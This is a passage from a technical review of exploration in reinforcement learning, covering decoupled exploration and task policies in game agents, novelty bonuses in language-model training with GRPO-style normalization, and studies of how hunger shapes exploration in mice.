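*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) introduces DEEP, a method that gives the exploration policy no task reward. To keep the agent from wandering into irrelevant places, DEEP multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action. If the task policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2, while the exploration policy has 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.08 and 0.18. After normalizing, the agent goes right 69% of the time. An action that the task policy almost never takes remains unlikely even if it is very novel.

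DEEP also uses current visit counts to recalculate the bonus for old data, whereas most methods keep the bonus the agent originally received. The exploration policy can then change quickly, and it doesn't need to converge because the designer never deploys it.

Whitney and colleagues tested agents in a 40-by-40 grid, starting each with 20 episodes from a skilled policy. An agent without a bonus soon learned the best route but explored nothing else. An agent with an ordinary bonus kept wandering. DEEP's task policy learned the route as fast as the agent without a bonus, and the DEEP agent explored far more than the other two.

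The next experiments used four simulated control tasks, each in its original version and in a version with sparse rewards, with eight runs per method. Adding an ordinary bonus to SAC (soft actor-critic), a strong standard algorithm, significantly hurt performance in two of the original tasks. It helped in two of the sparse versions and hurt in the other two. DEEP never did worse than SAC alone, and it learned much faster when rewards were sparse. The ordinary bonus had the same weight in every task, so tuning the weight for each task might have reduced DEEP's lead.

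Even with separate policies, systematic exploration isn't always the best choice. When Whitney and colleagues put a very small goal close to the start, SAC's random movements found it sooner than DEEP did.

### Two value estimates with one policy

The RND agent of Burda and colleagues also separates the two rewards, but only in its value estimates. It still trains a single policy to maximize their sum.

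Burda and colleagues expected the split itself to help, because the network learns from two separate signals and the task reward doesn't change during training, but it didn't. Whitney and colleagues similarly found that giving one policy two value estimates never worked better than using an ordinary bonus, so DEEP's advantage can't come from the second value estimate alone.

### Switching between the policies

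In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) divide each episode into up to eight parts and pick one of the two policies at random for each part. Both policies learn from all the data. None of the more elaborate schedules they tried was consistently better than random choice.

In a three-dimensional maze test, the agent starts between two corridors. One contains apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at its far end. Agents trained on the sum of task reward and an ICM or RND bonus often learned to collect the apples instead of the large reward. Only the agent that alternated between separate exploration and task policies learned to reach the large reward in all three runs.

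The maze experiment tests whether an agent can explore despite easy rewards nearby. It doesn't test whether switching protects an agent from a distracting bonus, because the distraction here is part of the task reward. A single policy has to balance the apples against the bonus at every step. The exploration policy receives no reward for apples, so it walks past them. Once the exploration policy has found the large reward, the task policy can learn from the stored data.

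Zhang and colleagues used a new bonus, which is high where a small move greatly changes the places the agent is likely to visit next, such as at a doorway. Scheduling also helped agents with ICM and RND in the apple maze. In a harder maze of four rooms with exits that were very difficult to hit, it helped only with the new bonus. An agent with an ordinary ICM bonus reached the goal there in one run of three, and with scheduling it never did. The task policy moves at random until it has a reward to learn from, so half of the scheduled agent's time was probably wasted.

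The timing of the switches matters too. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) compared schedules on seven Atari games, using either RND or random actions to explore. Switching within episodes gave better overall scores than switching only between episodes or deciding at every step. To score highly, agents often had to spend well under half their time exploring, so an equal split probably gives too much time to exploration once the agent knows where some rewards are.

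Pîslar and colleagues also tried switching to exploration when the agent's value estimates turned out to be wrong. If the agent expected 10 points, then collected 2 and now expects 3 more, its estimate was off by 5 (ignoring discounting). In *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*, one version of this rule did better than exploring at regular intervals for the same share of the time.

### A family of policies

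Never Give Up's episodic bonus never fades, so the method needs a policy that isn't trained on the bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies at once, with λ ranging from 0 to 0.3, and evaluated the one with λ = 0. A single network represents all 32 and takes the policy's number as an input. The intermediate policies are meant to smooth training, since the policies at the two extremes may behave very differently.

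The table compares this with a version that has one policy trained on the bonus, and with a similar agent without a bonus. All of them trained for 35 billion frames, with three runs per game.

| Game | No bonus | One policy with bonus | 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
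| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

The family of policies helped most clearly in *Pong*, where the bonus ruined the single policy's performance but the family recovered almost the full score. In *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, the family did much worse than either alternative. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that learning about the bonus interfered with the task policy, since all 32 policies share one network.

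The shared network also seems to be the main way exploration helps the task policy, which benefits from what the network learns while training the other policies. By default, each policy learned only from data gathered at its own λ, and mixing in data from the others slightly lowered the average score in hard games.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the policy with the largest λ scored higher than the task policy. Getting beyond about 16,000 points requires a long series of moves without immediate reward, which the task policy had trouble learning. A designer should therefore compare several policies on task reward before assuming that the one with λ at 0 is best.

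*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), by most of the same team, addressed these weaknesses. It gave the task reward and the bonus separate networks, and added a program that chooses a policy for each episode, favouring those with high recent task scores but still trying the others. The program also chooses the policy for evaluation, and in the game *H.E.R.O.* it generally chose one with a large λ.

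The Agent57 paper illustrates the need for separate networks with an empty room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin, which ends the episode. The task policy should go straight to the coin, while the exploration policy should avoid it and visit every other square. With a shared network, the task policy failed increasingly as λ, the weight on the curiosity bonus, grew. Separate networks made it much more robust. On ten difficult Atari games, removing the separate networks lowered Agent57's average score relative to human play by more than 20%. Splitting the value estimate seems to matter more when a single network would have to represent policies with opposite aims.

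Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark in 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of continuous play, for the last, *Skiing*. Later work needed far fewer frames. In *Alien*, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion frames, while MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 41,000 after 200 million.

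### Exploring first and training a policy afterwards

Go-Explore completely separates exploring from learning the task. In its first phase, it fills an archive of visited places and keeps the best sequence of actions it has found for reaching each one. The agent returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, so this phase needs neither a policy nor a curiosity bonus.

One randomly repeated action can ruin a stored sequence of actions, so the second phase trains a policy, using the best sequences as demonstrations. The policy starts near the end of a demonstration and practises until it does at least as well as the demonstration, then starts from an earlier point. Actions are randomly repeated during this phase, so the policy learns to recover from small disturbances.

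In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Ecoffet and colleagues found action sequences that scored 24,758 points on average, and the policies trained on these demonstrations averaged 43,791. Training can improve on the demonstrations because it is better at fine adjustments and can combine what it learns from ten of them. But the average fell from 13,385 to 7,588 in *Gravitar* and from 3,074 to 2,281 in *Venture*. The trained policies were tested under harder conditions, with actions randomly repeated.

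The method also solved the robot-arm task in which an agent with a count bonus had found no reward in a billion frames. The first phase took about 20 million frames. The trained policies put the object on the correct shelf in 99% of trials, including those with shelves behind latched doors.

The second phase takes a lot of computation. Ecoffet and colleagues ran it on only 11 Atari games, although the first phase had found better-than-human scores in all 55 they tried. It may also fail if a sequence of actions depended on luck that no policy can reproduce. One variant makes the second phase unnecessary by training a policy to return to the chosen place instead of restoring a saved state. With hand-designed descriptions of each place, this variant averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

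*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the same principle but replaces the archive with a tree search directed toward states with high reducible uncertainty. It argues that training a policy to maximize a bonus may be an inherently inefficient way to explore, and notes that even the strongest such methods remain limited in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, especially when the games include randomness.

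### Errors from another policy's data

A task policy that never acts during training can't correct its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates. Suppose every action in some state is really worth 0.5, but the agent has hardly tried one of them and estimates its value at 0.8. DQN-style learning uses the highest estimate as the value of the state, so the error spreads to earlier states. If the task policy were acting, it would try the action, and the result would lower the estimate. When only the exploration policy acts, the error lasts until that policy happens to try the action. Curiosity makes this more likely, but only while the bonus for that action is high.

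This may be why the DQN task policies did so badly in Hallway, although Schäfer and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Their A2C and PPO task policies avoid taking the highest estimate, but they need a correction for the difference between the policies. It multiplies each update by

ρ = (task policy's probability of the action) / (exploration policy's probability of the action)

If the task policy takes an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, the ratio of these probabilities, ρ, is 90, and a single unusual observation can dominate an update. In the 14-row Deep Sea, swings in ρ coincided with some of the sudden drops in the task policy's return. Capping ρ gave similar results.

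Penalizing differences between the two policies made training more stable. But if the penalty is too strong, the policies become nearly identical, which removes the advantage of having two. EIPO also has this mismatch between its paired policies. In DEEP, the task policy influences every action, which should make the problem less severe.

Schäfer and colleagues also tried training the exploration policy on the bonus alone, which increased the mismatch. In the ten-row Deep Sea, the task policy still learned to open the chest from an exploration policy that never earned high returns. In Hallway, with the goal 20 squares away, the task policy did worse.

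*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploration policies, each on its own bonus, and calculates how changing each one would affect the task reward it earns. It then uses these calculations to update a base policy. The method still depends on at least one exploration policy finding some task reward.

### How the exploration policy can still fail

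Separating the policies leaves the exploration policy just as vulnerable to noise. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed this in a maze of 21 by 21 squares whose walls changed colour at random on every step. Agents using RND or fixed random features learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the episode, but then moved back and forth between two squares. An agent whose features came from predicting its own actions explored the maze properly. The maze had no task reward, but if it had, a task policy trained on the RND agent's data would have learned about little more than those two squares.

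The data may also be poor for less obvious reasons. Viteri and colleagues propose judging exploration by how well an agent's experience can replace the experience it would have had under other policies, which is what a task policy needs from the data. By this standard, an agent that skips inspecting the machine with the alarm gathers worse data than it could. Count bonuses, prediction-error bonuses, and some information-gain bonuses all share this flaw.

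The exploration policy can also do damage while it runs, even if the designer doesn't plan to deploy it. Attraction to danger can make the data worse too. In *Pitfall!*, a version of Never Give Up with one policy scored 15,200 without RND and 9,400 with it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that the score may have been lower partly because the agent played with dangerous objects and partly because an on-screen timer made familiar rooms look new.

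### When each design is worth the cost

Fully separate training makes most sense when the bonus persists and the agent can take only a limited number of steps in the environment, as with a physical robot. The second policy adds computation but reuses data the agent has already collected. DEEP has the better evidence on control tasks, and it is particularly suitable if the designer already uses an off-policy algorithm such as SAC. The designer still needs to protect the exploration policy from noise and restrict dangerous actions.

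Switching between the exploring and task policies within an episode suits tasks where small rewards near the start keep the agent from looking further. It works poorly if the task policy has never found a reward, unless random movement is useful. A large family of policies like Agent57's is reasonable when one agent must handle many different tasks and simulated experience is easy to generate.

Go-Explore is the strongest option for very hard exploration problems if the simulator can save and restore its state and the designer can describe places in a way that groups similar ones. Otherwise, the designer needs the variant that trains a policy to return to places already reached, which takes more steps in the environment.

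A single policy with two value estimates is enough if the only aim is to use different discount factors for the bonus and the task reward, or to keep counting future bonuses after the agent dies. A second policy is also probably unnecessary if the bonus fades and the single policy does as well as a good known solution.

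## Adding novelty bonuses to language-model training

Language models have the same exploration problem as agents in games. If none of a model's attempts at a question succeeds, training has no reward to learn from. Since 2025, several research groups have added novelty bonuses to this training. Most train a single policy on the sum of the task reward and the bonus. A standard step in the algorithm can then make the bonus weight, λ, irrelevant.

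### Training against a verifier

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. The discount factor γ is usually 1, and the reward is usually zero until the answer is complete. The task reward then comes from a verifier, a program that marks the answer right or wrong, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests.

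Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so this environment contains no randomness and therefore no noisy TV. All the randomness comes from the model, which samples each token from a probability distribution, so the model can still produce unpredictable text whenever a bonus makes this worthwhile.

The most common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of the group. The group-normalized advantage of answer i is

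Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

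### Why models settle on a few kinds of solution

Suppose a model solves a type of problem with algebra 40% of the time and with geometry 4% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. In 100 answers, training reinforces algebra about 40 times and geometry about 4 times, so algebra's lead grows even though both methods work equally well here. The model may then no longer try geometry on a problem that only geometry can solve.

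Two measures show the effect. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 17.5% and its average pass@64 is 98%. If training raises the 30% to 90% and lowers the 5% to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@64 falls to 50%.

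Tuyls, Foster and colleagues observed this pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, 2025). GRPO improved on the original model at small k but did worse than it at large k.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, studied which reasoning habits a model loses during reinforcement learning. They trained OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's correct puzzle solutions, then used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also normalizes rewards within the group. A second, smaller model labelled each part of the reasoning. In mathematics, the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often after GSPO and abandoned an approach 80% less often. On the training puzzles, both habits fell by at least 95% as the success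 rate rose.

The likely reason is that a model whose first approach usually works gains little from considering others. Losing those alternatives matters more on problems where the first approach fails. But narrowing doesn't always reduce what a model can solve, since pass@32 on the hard mathematics problems rose from 23% to 29%.

A novelty bonus is meant to counteract this narrowing by giving extra reward to unusual answers.

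### How normalization cancels the weight

Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, so every task reward is 0. One answer is unusual and has a novelty bonus of 0.6, and the other seven have 0.2. With λ at 1, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.132, so the unusual answer's advantage is 0.35/0.132 = 2.65. With λ at 0.01, the mean is 0.0025 and the standard deviation 0.00132, and the advantage is again 2.65. In general,

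Aᵢ = (λbᵢ − λb̄) / (λσ) = (bᵢ − b̄) / σ

where b̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bonuses. The weight cancels, and the update follows novelty alone.

The same happens if all eight answers are correct. Each reward is then 1 + λbᵢ, and subtracting the mean removes the 1. The table shows the advantages in both cases and in a mixed group of four correct and four wrong answers, where the unusual answer is correct.

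| Group | λ | Unusual answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| All wrong | 0.01 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| All correct | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| All correct | 0.01 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1.51 | 0.80 if correct, −0.98 if wrong |
| Mixed | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 if correct, −1.00 if wrong |

Without a bonus, a single correct answer among seven wrong ones also gets an advantage of 2.65, so training reinforces an unusual mistake as strongly as a rare success. In the all-correct group, training makes seven correct answers less likely because they resemble each other.

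Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Subtracting only the mean would give the unusual answer an advantage of 0.0035 at λ = 0.01. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly helps. With a constant of one millionth, the advantage is halved only when λ falls to about 0.000008.

Uniform groups are common. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 43% of groups, and one that answers correctly 2% of the time does so in 85%. The DAPO algorithm avoids the problem by discarding uniform groups and sampling more questions until it has enough mixed ones. In *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), DAPO had to generate about three batches of answers for every batch it used, which suggests that at least half of the groups were uniform.

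### What counts as a novel answer

Researchers have measured the novelty of an answer in several ways. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, use the model's surprise at its own answer:

b = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to token oₜ before writing it. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 has a bonus of 0.11, and one whose tokens all had a probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 0.69.

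This differs from an entropy bonus, an older method that rewards the model for spreading its probability over many tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 whichever token it writes, so the entropy bonus is the same for both. The surprise, however, is 0.11 for the common token and 2.30 for the rare one.

Dai and colleagues also tried converting each answer's features into a short code and counting how often each code occurred. Most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts contained little information.

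Tuyls and colleagues use similar features without dividing them into cells. They average the model's internal activations over the whole answer to get a list of numbers, h, and calculate

b = hᵀ(cI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹h

where the sum covers every answer in the group, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. This is the same kind of formula as in E3B, the episodic bonus tested on the invisible path. The bonus is low if many answers have features pointing in the same direction. With c at 1 and features of length 1, seven answers that share a direction each get 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125, while an eighth at right angles to them gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

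Maniparambil and colleagues also use surprise, but they measure it with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the standard of novelty doesn't shift during training. The model's answers can be 25,000 tokens long and are mostly predictable text, so the researchers average the surprise of only the 100 most surprising tokens.

A drawback of a frozen reference model is that the bonus doesn't fade with experience, unlike a count-based bonus or an RND error. A style of answer that has low probability under the old model keeps getting the bonus however often the new model uses it.

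Hu and colleagues use a small separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's greatest similarity to any other answer in the group or any recent correct answer to the same question.

### Which remedies restore the weight

Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a third of the size of the task reward. The total reward is

r + λ × min(|r|/3, b)

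so the bonus can't turn a negative reward into a positive one. Whether this helps in an all-wrong group depends on the verifier's scale. If a wrong answer scores 0, the limit is also 0 and there is no bonus. But Dai and colleagues' analysis gives wrong answers −1. With λ at 1, seven wrong answers with a surprise of 0.1 and one with 0.3 have total rewards of −0.9 and −0.7. The last answer still has a negative reward, but its advantage is 2.65.

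Dai and colleagues prove that their bonus makes training reduce confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The proof uses an update that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't rule out this problem.

Tuyls and colleagues give no bonus in groups where every answer is wrong, because they found that giving one hurt performance. Their bonus is at most 1 and its weight was 0.01, so in a group with four correct answers it could change an advantage by only about 0.02. Harm from such a small weight is the best practical evidence of the problem, although they don't attribute it to normalization. They keep the bonus in all-correct groups, where normalization still cancels the weight.

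Correctness gating goes further by never giving a bonus to a wrong answer, even in a mixed group. Maniparambil and colleagues use it with their frozen reference. They compare the novelty of the correct answers to a question, express each as a number of standard deviations from the average, limit it to between −2 and 2, and multiply by 0.1. This changes a correct answer's reward by at most 0.2. But if the whole group is correct, GSPO divides by the standard deviation again, which largely cancels the scaling by 0.1.

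Hu and colleagues' method, ExTra, combines correctness gating with a different order of operations. It normalizes the task rewards first and adds the bonus afterwards:

Aᵢ = (normalized task reward) + λbᵢ, where bᵢ = 0 for wrong answers

In the all-correct group, the first term is zero and the advantages are 0.6λ and 0.2λ, so the weight works as intended. In the all-wrong group, every advantage is zero. The argument for this order is algebraic, and the paper's ablations don't test it separately.

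| Method | Weight cancels if all are wrong | Weight cancels if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | Only if wrong answers score below 0 | Yes |
| Representation-based bonus | No, the bonus is off | Yes |
| Frozen-reference bonus | No, the bonus is off | Yes |
| ExTra | No, the bonus is off | No |

Correctness gating leaves the model with no signal on questions it never answers correctly, where it most needs to explore. ExTra's second mechanism for these questions takes the part of a failed answer that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from there in a later batch. This resembles Go-Explore, which returns to a promising place before exploring further.

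The choice of starting point is only slightly better than chance. Across 600 partial answers to 22 problems, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and its success rate when continuing from the partial answer was −0.23.

### How much the bonuses helped

The table compares each bonus with the same training without it. The figures are percentages.

| Method and model | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
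| CDE, Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2 → 50.6 (average of four tests) | 41.9 → 48.5 (AIME 2024, k = 16) |
| Frozen-reference bonus, OLMo3-7B | 2.8 → 3.2 (OlymMATH-Hard) | 29.0 → 36.0 (OlymMATH-Hard, k = 32) |
| ExTra, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1 → 52.0 (average of six tests) | 66.4 → 73.2 (average of six tests, k = 16) |

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Tuyls and colleagues' model needed 80 answers per question to match the success rate GRPO reached with 256. It also avoided GRPO's decline at large k (the number of answers per question), with only limited losses at small k. Each training step took about 37% longer.

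The gains in pass@k are larger than those in pass@1, as expected from a method that preserves variety. A bonus is therefore most useful when the designer can sample many answers and check them all, and less useful when users will see only one.

Several of these gains depend on a few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so CDE's 6.6-point gain there is about two questions. ExTra's gains on AIME 2024 and 2025, about nine questions in total, account for 5.0 of the 6.8 points it gained in average pass@16. ExTra's gains were smaller with a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, at 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 for pass@16.

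Of the 100 problems in OlymMATH-Hard, the model trained with the frozen-reference bonus solved 16 that the model trained without it didn't, and failed on 9 that the other solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On the easier OlymMATH problems, the bonus lowered pass@32 from 73.0% to 71.0%.

The bonus also lowered pass@1 on two of the puzzles the model trained on, from 79.5% to 46.0% on Bridges and from 57.0% to 47.0% on Undead, though pass@1 rose from 53.5% to 66.7% on Pattern and slightly on Galaxies. A designer who cared about the training task might well have been better off without the bonus.

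Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain in mathematics to the return of tentative ideas and changes of approach in the model's reasoning. One problem asks for the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron. The model trained without a bonus failed all 32 attempts, and in 14 of them it gave the obtuse angle between the two directions. In one attempt, the model trained with the bonus first found the same angle, then rechecked its work several times and cited the convention that the angle between two lines is the acute one.

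Such cases account for a small part of the gain. The model with the bonus produced 24 correct answers on the 16 problems that only it solved, and in three of them it tried an idea and then abandoned it. It did so in a much smaller share of failed attempts, though (8 of 488).

ExTra's novelty bonus alone raised average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. Its other mechanism, continuing from partial answers, raised pass@1 only to 48.0% when used alone and lowered pass@16 to 65.2%, probably because it made the answers more alike.

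All these experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and nearly all the tests were in mathematics.

### Varied mistakes, odd wording and runaway entropy

Correctness gating prevents the model from earning a bonus for varied mistakes only when the verifier can recognize those mistakes. A verifier that checks only the final number will accept an answer that reaches it through faulty reasoning, and the bonus then gives extra reward if that reasoning is unusual. Designers should therefore read a sample of the answers marked correct that earned the highest bonuses.

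A novelty bonus can also reward superficial differences. When Hu and colleagues rewarded unusual four-token sequences instead of unusual meaning, pass@1 was almost as high (51.0% versus 52.0%), but pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. They suggest that the model was rewording the same solutions.

Tuyls and colleagues found a similar problem when they used their measure to pick varied answers from a large pool. Picking novel answers usually led to a correct one sooner than picking at random, but not when the model had generated the pool at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. They suspect that incoherent answers scored as novel. The method also didn't help the weakest models and sometimes made their results worse.

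This makes another of their results harder to interpret. The original model assigned lower probability to their trained model's answers than to the GRPO-trained model's, which they take as a sign of new behavior. Odd wording would also lower the probability, although the improvement in pass@k suggests that at least some of the novelty was useful.

Rewarding surprise can also make a model increasingly random. When the bonus uses the exact probabilities from which the model samples its text, the average bonus equals the entropy of the model's output distribution, so the model can increase its bonus by writing less predictably. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise itself.

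CDE guards against this by reducing the weight during training. With a constant weight, the entropy kept fluctuating and the average pass@1 was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Decreasing the weight linearly gave 48.7%, and decreasing it along a smooth curve gave 49.7%. Keeping the weight high and then abruptly removing the bonus gave the best result, 50.6%.

Dai and colleagues attribute this to the value of strong early exploration. Normalization may also contribute, because in a uniform group, gradually lowering the weight has no effect until it reaches zero.

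CDE's second bonus is based on disagreement rather than the model's surprise. Several copies of the value estimate each learn from different data, and the bonus is how much they disagree about the reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues used it with PPO, which doesn't normalize rewards within a group. With 16 copies, average pass@1 rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two it hardly changed. The disagreement shrank during training, as it should.

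Maniparambil and colleagues compared their bonus with entropy-based alternatives in small pilot runs, with shorter answers and two puzzles instead of four. The table shows each run's best pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard.

| Pilot run | Best pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Frozen-reference bonus | 28.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 28.0% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 17.0% |
| Entropy added to the advantage, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 14.0% |

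Performance with the entropy bonus peaked at step 5 and then declined, while the frozen-reference run stayed stable through step 20. Both runs that added entropy to the advantage scored below the 23.0% the model achieved before any reinforcement learning.

The pilots can't show whether either of the better bonuses helped, because the only baseline without a bonus (29.0%) came from a full-scale run. They suggest that entropy bonuses are harder to keep stable. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which entropy bonuses produced no significant gains in language-model training.

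ExTra's order of operations restores the effect of the bonus weight λ, so designers can tune it, but they still have to find a value that works. With λ at 1, average pass@1 was 52.0% and pass@16 was 73.2%. With λ at 5, they fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, well below GRPO without a bonus.

### Whether sampling varied answers is curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues against calling such methods curious. Its co-authors include Schmidhuber, who proposed the original curiosity bonuses in 1991. The paper argues that a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and retain what it has learned. It cites CDE as a method with the wrong target, because CDE's bonus measures surprise at the model's own text.

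They illustrate the difference with an agent that investigates a new material. A merely varied agent generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious one predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so one could reply that the model does learn from its experience. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these changes happen during training, whereas a curious agent should revise its predictions while it is acting. But most of the game-playing agents in the research they draw on also explored during training and had fixed weights during testing. If training counts as acting for those agents, it should count for language models too.

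Their criticism also applies only to the first of CDE's two bonuses. In training against a verifier, the main uncertainty about the environment is how the verifier will mark an answer. CDE's second bonus is based on predictions of that mark and shrinks as the predictions improve. This is much closer to the disagreement bonuses in games than to sampling at a higher temperature.

Another reply is that a model's predictions improve as it reads the results of its actions, even if its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet their first two requirements. But they point out that the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn from them, and that it loses the improvement once the results no longer fit in its context window.

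They also accept that varied sampling is useful, so a bonus that raises pass@k can still be worth using. But the objection is a reason not to expect such a bonus to make a model investigate anything. They propose testing for investigation by giving an agent two actions that are about equally good for the task. A curious agent should choose the more informative one, and should stop doing so when the designer removes the bonus.

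## How hunger and threat control exploration in animals

A mouse that approaches an unfamiliar object may find food, but it may also meet a predator. Hunger makes mice explore more and take more risks. A separate response to possible threats limits their exploration, and hunger weakens this response.

### A toy block in a familiar arena

In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) compared hungry mice, at 80% to 90% of their normal weight, with mice that could eat freely. Each mouse spent about 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty arena 60 cm across. The researchers then put a toy building block near one corner. There was no food in the arena, so the mice had no reason to expect a meal.

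The nine hungry mice spent more time within 7 cm of the block than the eight well-fed mice did, though they didn't approach it significantly more often. They also spent a larger share of that time with their tails closer to the block than their noses. A wary mouse stretches its nose towards an object and keeps its tail back, so researchers take an exposed tail as a sign that the mouse perceives less risk.

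The hungry mice also moved more predictably from one moment to the next. A higher ε in ε-greedy exploration would make behaviour more random, so hunger doesn't work that way. Kamath and colleagues think the mice may have been searching more systematically.

### The dopamine signal that hunger weakens

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, best known for signalling that a reward was better or worse than expected. But Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that new cues alone caused a strong dopamine response in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In another part of the striatum, the same cues caused no dopamine response until the researchers had paired them with a reward.

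Kamath and colleagues measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten hungry and eight well-fed mice. Dopamine rose as a mouse approached the block and peaked as the mouse began to retreat. On the first few visits, the response was about the same in both groups, but it faded faster in the hungry mice. Hunger seems to have made them get used to the block sooner.

The longer visits could have caused some of this difference, since a mouse that stays longer can learn more each time. But the hungry mice also had smaller responses on visits when they kept their tails behind them, and their retreat speed wasn't significantly different.

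To test whether the dopamine affects exploration, the researchers made the relevant neurons sensitive to light in nine hungry mice. Whenever a mouse came near the block, a laser triggered a burst of dopamine about as large as the response to a foot shock. These mice spent less time near the block and exposed their tails less than nine hungry control mice, which had the laser but no light-sensitive neurons. Mice in which the laser released more dopamine spent less time exploring. Both groups ate the same amount afterwards, so a loss of hunger doesn't explain the difference.

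The laser produced dopamine bursts about as large as a well-fed mouse's natural response on its first retreats. But the natural response fades even in well-fed mice, while the laser kept producing bursts on every visit. The experiment shows that this dopamine can suppress exploration, but it may exaggerate how much of the normal difference between hungry and well-fed mice the dopamine explains.

AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus link exploration to hunger. They become active during fasting and make animals eat. Kamath and colleagues used a drug to activate these neurons in well-fed mice and inhibit them in hungry ones. The table shows the changes relative to control mice.

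| | AgRP neurons switched on, well-fed mice | AgRP neurons inhibited, hungry mice |
|---|---|---|
| Time near the block | More | Less |
| Share of that time with tail exposed | More | Less |
| Number of visits | No clear change | Fewer |
| Dopamine on retreat | Less | More |
| Food eaten afterwards | More | No clear change |

Exploration and dopamine moved in opposite directions in both cases. Surprisingly, inhibiting the AgRP neurons didn't reduce eating in hungry mice, probably because the drug only partly silenced them and a small number of active ones is enough to drive feeding.

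AgRP neurons probably act through the lateral hypothalamus, by inhibiting cells there that would otherwise excite the dopamine neurons. The direct evidence for this route is limited. In slices of brain tissue, activating AgRP fibres inhibited 3 of the 13 candidate cells tested. Other routes may also contribute.

The dopamine signal also rose when mice found and ate chocolate pellets that arrived at random, so it doesn't respond only to threat. This response showed no sign of fading over ten pellets. Menegas and colleagues recorded responses to pleasant, unpleasant and neutral events. The signal seems to track how striking an event is, and a mouse facing something unfamiliar may treat that as a first estimate of danger.

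### A predator that charges but never bites

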